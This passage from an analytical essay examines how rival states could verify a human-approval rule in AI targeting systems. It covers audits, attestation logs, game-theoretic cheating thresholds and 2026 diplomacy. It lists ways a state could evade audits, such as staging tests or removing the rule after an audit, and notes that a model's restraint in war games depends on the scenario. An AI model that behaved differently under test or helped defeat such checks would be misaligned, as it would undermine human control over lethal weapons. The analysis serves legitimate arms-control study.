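| Open Skies Treaty | Many | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Many | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Many | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | Many | 13.8 |

Treaties on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average than the rest, but there are many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, in which both sides have the same reason and ability to demand strict checks. The Iran deal fits this explanation poorly, because Iran accepted inspections in return for sanctions relief. The score also measures what a treaty provides for, not whether inspectors caught anyone. The Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.8 points with no formal inspection process, and defectors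 had to expose the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme.

Wan and colleagues think AI agreements could most easily adopt lighter measures, such as reporting duties and triggers, and that deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to achieve or justify. But they also find that verification works best when it prioritises access and triggers. This is awkward for a constraint layer, because examining the chips, code, model and wiring requires deep access. Sealed logs that A opens only on request come closest to the lighter measures.

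### Civilian auditors

Most experience in auditing AI is civilian. Many governments have set up AI safety or security institutes to measure the risks of advanced AI and improve methods of testing it. Independent groups such as METR, an American non-profit, also test models. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, and several American developers have committed to external auditors under a voluntary White House accord. An Illinois law provides for audits from 2028, and California has a registry for AI auditors.

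These arrangements do little for B. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military use. An American state cannot order the Pentagon to open its weapons to auditors, and a company can admit evaluators to its own offices but not to a customer's command post. A national institute might well test the models its own armed forces use, but it works for one of the two governments, so the other has little reason to trust its findings. The civilian arrangements can, however, train people whom an inspectorate could later hire.

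There may not be enough auditors. Afina and Mannsperger report that courses teach many people to build AI systems but very few to make them fail, so the organisations that buy such systems often cannot check the developer's claims. The point came from a speaker for Advai, which tests AI systems and supported the conference. The company therefore had an interest in making this argument, though it is plausible.

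### What is missing

Küsters and Conradie are right in the literal sense that no international body has the staff, methods and right of entry to audit a military AI system. Fujimoto and Benz likewise find that the engineering infrastructure for monitoring such systems across rival states does not exist. But part of what an audit needs is already available, since people know how to review a short program, trace a wire and check a signed log.

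The number of auditors is probably the smallest problem. If A has 200 targeting servers and teams of five spend four days at each, twice a year, the audits take 8,000 working days in the field. B needs a little over 50 auditors if each can travel for 150 days a year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers in advanced AI at $500,000 to $3 million. At $500,000 each, B's auditors would cost about $27 million a year, which a defence ministry could afford even if the salaries were too high for an international organisation's pay scale. Keeping auditors may be harder than paying them. The OPCW loses experience because it limits its staff to seven years' service.

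The lack of a reliable test of how a model behaves in a crisis is a more serious problem than a shortage of staff, because more staff would not make up for it. Any method would also need frequent revision, since AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. The OPCW, by contrast, still largely relies on procedures from 1997.

More money would not solve the problem of clearances, because A will want to choose who reads its code and B will distrust anyone A chooses. The two sides could pair their experts and have them work only in a sealed room, but each side would still have to accept that the other's expert would leave with some knowledge.

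The auditors also need a mandate, and only A can give them one for its own weapons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. However, it expects rules for data centres to become verifiable in that time.

### Should AI researchers lead?

Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control. Diplomats and weapons inspectors know how rivals reach agreements, but most of the people who understand how models fail work on AI, and many of them focus on the long-term risks of superintelligent systems rather than military uses.

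Fujimoto and Benz's research programme begins with definitions. Rival states would have to agree on which capabilities to prohibit and how to measure them, and then on which parts of a system to share with inspectors: the weights, code, training data or logs. Fujimoto and Benz regard human oversight as essential until such definitions exist. They also want researchers to test whether the amount of computing behind an AI system predicts its dangers better for military systems than for AI in general. If it did, states could limit the computing, which is easier to measure, but this would not help B check a rule about human approval.

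They also propose building what political scientists call an *epistemic community*, a network of experts who share knowledge and standards of proof across borders. Their model is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists worked to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in world politics. Leading AI conferences could take on a similar task. AI researchers who want to take part should first learn how arms-control specialists think about deterrence and verification.

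There is a strong case for involving AI researchers, since nobody else can design the model tests, but a weaker one for having them lead. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification regime after decades of negotiation. They blame the many governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of the research and its civilian uses. If they are right, a lack of biologists was not the obstacle. AI has the same three features. Many AI researchers also work for companies that supply armed forces, so a rival state may not see them as neutral.

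According to *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997), the leaders of the first American INF inspection teams spoke Russian, had commanded small units, and helped to choose their teams' linguists and technical specialists. Other early recruits had served in units that operated the American missiles or as military attachés in the Soviet Union. Similarly, an officer who has used a targeting system might lead an AI audit team that includes a model tester and a chip specialist.

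### Starting with two states

The United States had no inspection agency when it signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. The new On-Site Inspection Agency received its first 40 staff in February 1988 and carried out its first inspection on 1 July, less than seven months after the signing.

Careful preparation helped the agency. The Federation of American Scientists describes week-long meetings in March, April and May at which the two sides settled practical details, including the inspectors' housing. In April a Soviet delegation toured the Utah factory. The agency also held mock inspections in the United States and Europe before the real ones began. By the Federation's count, it had carried out 452 inspections under the treaty and escorted 270 foreign teams. A would likewise need staff to accompany B's auditors and protect A's other secrets.

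Agreements with more members took more people and more time. The agency grew from 241 staff at the end of 1990 to 517 a year later, largely to prepare for a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that had six official languages. It held about 100 mock inspections in the year before that treaty took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force only in 1997. But Willford notes that American and Soviet officials began visiting each other's chemical weapons sites in June 1990, years before the OPCW had any inspectors.

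A and B would not have to commit permanently to one model. A draft treaty on a different subject, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China each run verification based on their own intelligence services, alongside a joint technical body.

Still, the speed with which the INF inspection teams were prepared in 1988 is a poor guide to how soon A and B could carry out the whole audit. Those inspectors mostly counted, weighed and measured objects that both sides had described in the treaty. A and B might prepare teams to check the rule code, the wiring and the logs about as quickly, but they cannot set a date for a reliable test of the model.

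They could begin with a joint exercise that exposes no real weapon. Engineers from both sides would build a dummy system with a targeting server that runs the 60-second rule, a launcher that fires nothing and a log of invented attacks. One team would hide faults in the system, such as a second cable to the launcher, an exercise mode that only records violations, or one server in eight with an old rule file. The other team would audit it, and then the teams would swap roles. If the auditors missed 6 of 30 hidden faults, A and B would have a first measured estimate of how often a cheating state might pass, to replace the 20 percent assumed in the earlier example.

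## Would states accept such checks, and how good must they be?

A and B could run a joint exercise with a dummy system to measure how many hidden faults their auditors miss, but they would still have to judge whether missing 6 out of 30 is good enough. Some people in both capitals would oppose an agreement however well the auditors performed.

### The case against an agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article from an American security think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should not negotiate limits on AI with China at all. They believe that American law would make the Pentagon more or less obey a treaty limit on its AI, while China's leaders intend to cheat and would make sure that nobody enforced the limit at home. They also argue that China would gain from anything that slowed the United States, because China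 is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them.

They also doubt that inspectors would find anything to inspect. Arms control has traditionally counted weapons and capped their number. One AI model can do office work, write fraudulent emails and help design proteins on the same day without any change in a country's inventory. A country's strength in AI depends on chips, model weights, engineers and electricity, which its civilian economy also needs.

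Dodge and Hochberg's historical argument is the most damaging one for A and B, because it would apply even if the audit were perfect. After the First World War, the other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to enforce it. B could likewise catch A cheating and do nothing. Dodge and Hochberg add that a state willing to cheat can use an agreement to learn about its rival's weapons.

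Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled people. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these supplies could last five to ten years. According to a footnote, the AI model Claude wrote most of the article's middle section, which contains most of the argument about verification, and they edited it.

The argument about inspection works better against a general limit on AI than against a narrow one. To check A's 60-second rule, auditors would examine a short program and the cable to a launcher, without needing to know everything the model could do. Dodge and Hochberg do not discuss checks of this kind. Their own policy, export controls, also requires someone to keep track of chips, and they report that this has gone badly. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips, and at least eleven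 Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. One advantage of export controls over a treaty is that they don't need China's consent.

The prediction that China would cheat is harder to assess because it concerns a government's intentions. But it doesn't settle whether verification is worthwhile, since a state that was sure its rival would keep its word would not need inspectors.

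### Which limits have lasted

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre conclude from the history of earlier weapons that a ban on all military AI is unworkable, but that limits on particular uses might succeed if states want them and can make them work.

States are most willing to give up weapons that are not especially useful. Most of the world has renounced chemical weapons, but nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering. Whether a limit works depends on how clear it is, whether states control their forces well enough to comply, whether others can verify that they do, and how many states have to take part.

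Three cases from the world wars show how limits fail:

- *Poison gas.* Before 1914, states had outlawed gas only when projectiles released it. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which the wording technically allowed.
- *Submarines.* The law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew on board before sinking the ship. Germany tried to comply at first, but a submarine on the surface was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship.
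- *Bombing of cities.* In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint both sides had shown collapsed.

By these standards, A's approval rule has some strengths. A program leaves less room for loopholes than a sentence in a treaty, and only two states have to agree. But the submarine case suggests the rule would be hard to sustain for drones, because jamming would put the side that kept it at a similar disadvantage. A and B might therefore keep the rule in command posts and abandon it at the front. A single accident could also end the agreement, such as a faulty rule-checker letting through a strike on one of B's towns.

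Lamberth and Scharre find that states keep to a limit mostly because they fear a rival will respond in kind, and that whether the agreement is legally binding makes little difference. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This partly answers Dodge and Hochberg, because a state with contempt for treaties may still fear retaliation. It also means the first serious violation would probably end the agreement.

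### Showing enough without showing too much

Both sides also have to accept being watched. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that convinces a rival of compliance can also reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit in a war.

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, fixed and distinctive, so a rival can watch it from a distance. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. To find out which, inspectors have to enter a plant that may be full of unrelated commercial secrets.

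Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University, applies this to an imagined agreement between the United States and China to declare all very large training runs. Even a narrow report on compliance can reveal more than intended. A series of reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in the series may show how reliable its computers are. The state receiving the reports could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

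A's targeting servers would have the same problem. An hourly attestation report contains only hashes and a signature, but B could use a month of reports from 200 servers to work out when each one was switched on, restarted or out of action. If the servers in one district always restarted two days before an offensive, B would have warning of the next offensive.

Daley expects such fears to reinforce each other. State A fears spying and restricts access, so state B is less certain that A is complying. Politicians in B point to the uncertainty and demand more access, which makes A more fearful. Better AI can speed up the cycle because it helps B both find violations and extract secrets from the same data.

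Daley's main remedy is a requirement called *filterability*. The monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. For example, a device that both sides had examined could gather the reports from A's 200 servers and send B only a statement of whether all of them were valid. A would reveal much less, but B could no longer see whether one unit or fifty had stopped reporting.

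Researchers have measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six limited verification tasks. It is still conjecture whether they could do so across a whole agreement, against a hostile state. Daley also points out that safeguards on the monitoring equipment cannot limit what intelligence services infer from other sources.

### Three inspections or seven

No design removes all doubt, so governments have to decide how much they will accept. Daley gives the example of the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

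Neither number was a technical finding, as an invented example shows. Suppose instruments record 50 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections have a 6 percent chance of including the test, and seven have a 14 percent chance. If five of the 50 tremors are secret tests, the chances of visiting at least one are about 28 and 55 percent. A seismologist can estimate how many tremors are ambiguous, but whether 28 percent is enough depends on how much the cheating state values secret tests, how much it would lose if caught, and how much risk the other government will accept.

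The negotiators did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year still allowed underground tests, the only kind for which inspectors would have needed intrusive access.

Daley also describes how both camps used a real technical uncertainty. A state can weaken the seismic signal of a nuclear explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. Estimates of how well this would work depended on assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that favoured a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult the trick would be and what would happen to a state caught using it.

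The same argument is likely over A's constraint layer. A politician in B could always say that A might have an undeclared missile battery, and no audit could prove otherwise. Some technical objections would point to real defects, but others would be meant only to block the agreement. To make objections of that sort harder to raise, Daley proposes that both sides agree in advance on which methods of cheating to test, disclose who funds the tests, have others repeat them and publish the range of uncertainty. An international Group of Scientific Experts did similar work on nuclear tests for two decades, and its methods later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too quickly for work on that timescale, so Daley wants short rounds of testing that states can begin before they negotiate.

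### When does cheating pay?

How good the checks must be depends on what A could gain. In the simplest model, cheating does not pay if

*pC* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost to A of being caught and *G* the gain from cheating. If the cost is 50 and the gain is 10, in whatever units A uses, the threshold is 10/50, or 20 percent. Examining 5 percent of A's attack records gave a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of 10 violations, so in this case even such a light check would be enough.

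If war raises the gain to 100, the threshold becomes 100/50, or 200 percent, so A would cheat even if it were certain to be caught.

A's loss from being caught also depends on B's response. If A thinks B has only a 50 percent chance of acting on a violation, the expected loss falls to 25 and the threshold doubles to 40 percent. In Dodge and Hochberg's Versailles example, the expected loss was close to zero, so better detection would not have helped.

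The formula assumes that A keeps its gain even when B catches it. If B detects the violation early enough to deny A the benefit, as Nitze's standard requires, A gains only when it escapes detection. A then expects to lose by cheating if *pC* > (1 − *p*)*G*, which gives a threshold of *G*/(*G* + *C*) for *p*.

| Situation | Gain | Expected cost if caught | Detection needed to deter A |
|---|---|---|---|
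| Peacetime | 10 | 50 | Over 20% |
| Peacetime, B responds half the time | 10 | 25 | Over 40% |
| War, A keeps the gain | 100 | 50 | Impossible |
| War, B detects in time to deny the gain | 100 | 50 | Over 67% |

So in a war the speed of detection matters more than its probability. A log that B reads months later may deter A in peacetime, but by then A would already have benefited from a surprise attack. Hourly reports might prevent that if B could respond before A's missiles landed. The 67 percent threshold is also optimistic. If a desperate government put its loss from being caught at only 10, the threshold would be 91 percent.

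False accusations also matter. Küsters and Conradie note that clearing a cheat rewards cheating and erodes the agreement from within, while accusing a compliant state could start the arms race that the agreement was meant to prevent. If B punishes an honest state by mistake with probability *f*, that state has less to gain from honesty, and the condition becomes (*p* − *f*)*C* > *G*. The earlier invented inspection failed 80 percent of cheats and 5 percent of compliant states, so the left side is 0.75 × 50, or 37.5. The condition therefore holds for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 100.

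### A model with two rivals

Aarne and Petrie analyse a related problem in an appendix to their report on FlexHEG devices. In their model, two rival powers have agreed to limit how they develop and use AI, and each can keep the agreement or secretly break it. They assume that if one cheats, the other eventually finds out and abandons the agreement too, which starts an unrestricted race. The benefit of cheating therefore depends on how large a lead the cheat has by then.

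They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. *W* is the value of winning the race, *d* the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and *q* the chance that the first to cheat would win if there were no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Neither side gains by cheating if

*W*(1 − *d*)*q* < 1.

As an example, Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10 percent. The agreement is then stable if the first to cheat has less than a 74 percent chance of winning (1/(1.5 × 0.9)). They think rapid detection could keep the cheater's chance well below 74 percent, since a victim who learns of the violation early starts the race only slightly behind.

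The figure of 10 percent is partly based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie double that 5 percent because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous and could also lead to a war between great powers. The value of 1.5 for winning is a judgement about what states want, and raising it to 2 lowers the limit from 74 to 56 percent.

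The paper acknowledges that the model counts losing as just as bad as destruction, although most governments would rather lose to other people than see everyone destroyed. Correcting this would make cheating somewhat more attractive. The model also allows only full compliance or full defection, with no suspicious incidents or minor violations.

The model describes a long contest over AI development, and fits a targeting server less well. Removing a human approval step would rarely decide who dominates the world, so *W* might be smaller, but the chance of a mutual catastrophe might be smaller too. A crisis would also change the value of the agreement. If A expected an attack within days and valued the status quo at 0.5 instead of 1, the limit would fall from 74 to 37 percent. A side that strikes first could easily have better odds than that. Under both the model and the simpler deterrence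 condition, then, an agreement that is stable in peacetime may fail in a crisis.

The model also helps explain why a leading power might refuse to join. Aarne and Petrie think a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might still sign, but with their example values the left side of the condition is 1.08, slightly too high for the condition to hold. The leader would need to see a greater risk of catastrophe or receive concessions from the trailing state. Küsters and Conradie similarly argue that a state that believes it is level or ahead has less reason to accept limits, so the best time to agree is while nobody is sure who leads.

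### Three less demanding pathways

Küsters and Conradie want states to pursue verification partly for domestic reasons. A government under pressure to drop the human approval rule can defend the rule more easily if it can show voters and generals that the rule serves the country's strategic interests. Three of Küsters and Conradie's four pathways would require less of A than a constraint layer does.

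| Pathway | What B would learn about A's approval rule | What A would have to reveal | How A could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results | Little, unless the tests include the whole weapon system | How its models behave in a crisis | Stage the test |
| Limits on computing | Nothing | Chip stocks, power use and imports | Use a smaller model |
| Incident reporting | Whether the rule failed in a known strike | Its own mistakes | Stay silent or blame something else |
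| Constraint layer | Whether the agreed rule is loaded | Rule code, wiring and selected logs | Remove it after the audit |

Publishing test results has only a loose diplomatic precedent. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, encouraged AI developers to be open about their plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities, but did not commit to joint testing. Payne's war games also showed how much a model's restraint can depend on the scenario, so if A did publish results, it would have a strong incentive to choose those from scenarios in which its model showed restraint.

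Küsters and Conradie suggest making this pathway more precise by banning "human beyond the loop" systems, in which nobody can later reconstruct how an output was linked to a human decision. The ban would avoid the long dispute over how to define autonomy, because investigators would only need to check whether a usable record exists. A would have to keep a log, but not necessarily show it to B.

Limits on computing are the easiest to check. Only a few manufacturers make the necessary chips, and a large data centre's power use is hard to hide, so Küsters and Conradie consider these limits technically feasible now. But developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, which makes the limits less effective. The export controls that Dodge and Hochberg favour are a one-sided version of these limits.

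Incident reporting would also oblige states to help find the cause of each error. Küsters and Conradie admit that states would rather hide such failures, but the system would require them to give up little sovereignty at the start. A strike that destroys a clinic in B is also hard to hide from B. A can still hide the reason for the strike, but it could answer B's questions by opening its sealed record of that one attack. Incident reporting could therefore give both sides practice with logs before either had agreed to routine audits.

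Lamberth and Scharre would start with something similar, an agreement on incidents involving uncrewed ships. They find that arms control often builds on earlier success. For example, the ban on anti-personnel mines probably made the later ban on cluster munitions possible. The European Union could begin without a rival's consent. Küsters and Conradie recommend that its members report AI targeting errors to a shared, anonymised database modelled on accident reporting in civil aviation.

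Incident reporting looks like the best first step for A and B, because it concerns real attacks and can lead towards shared logs. But none of the three options lets B check before an attack whether the approval rule is in force.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Before the review conference in November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

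The compromise gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, Anews reports. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

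Neither news report mentions a rule on logs or inspections in the new mandate. The closest provision is still the traceability requirement in the expert group's earlier draft.

States that want a binding treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Küsters and Conradie would support such talks if the CCW remained blocked. The General Assembly does not need consensus, but the states with the most advanced weapons could stay away.

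After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They could not agree on the dialogue's name. In quotes published in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government calls it an "AI Dialogue". The quoted passages do not mention weapons, logs or inspections.

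On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He spoke ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping planned for Shenzhen later that month. These plans most resemble two of the less demanding pathways, incident reporting and the sharing of test results. An alert channel could also serve as the direct line A and B would need to explain missing reports.
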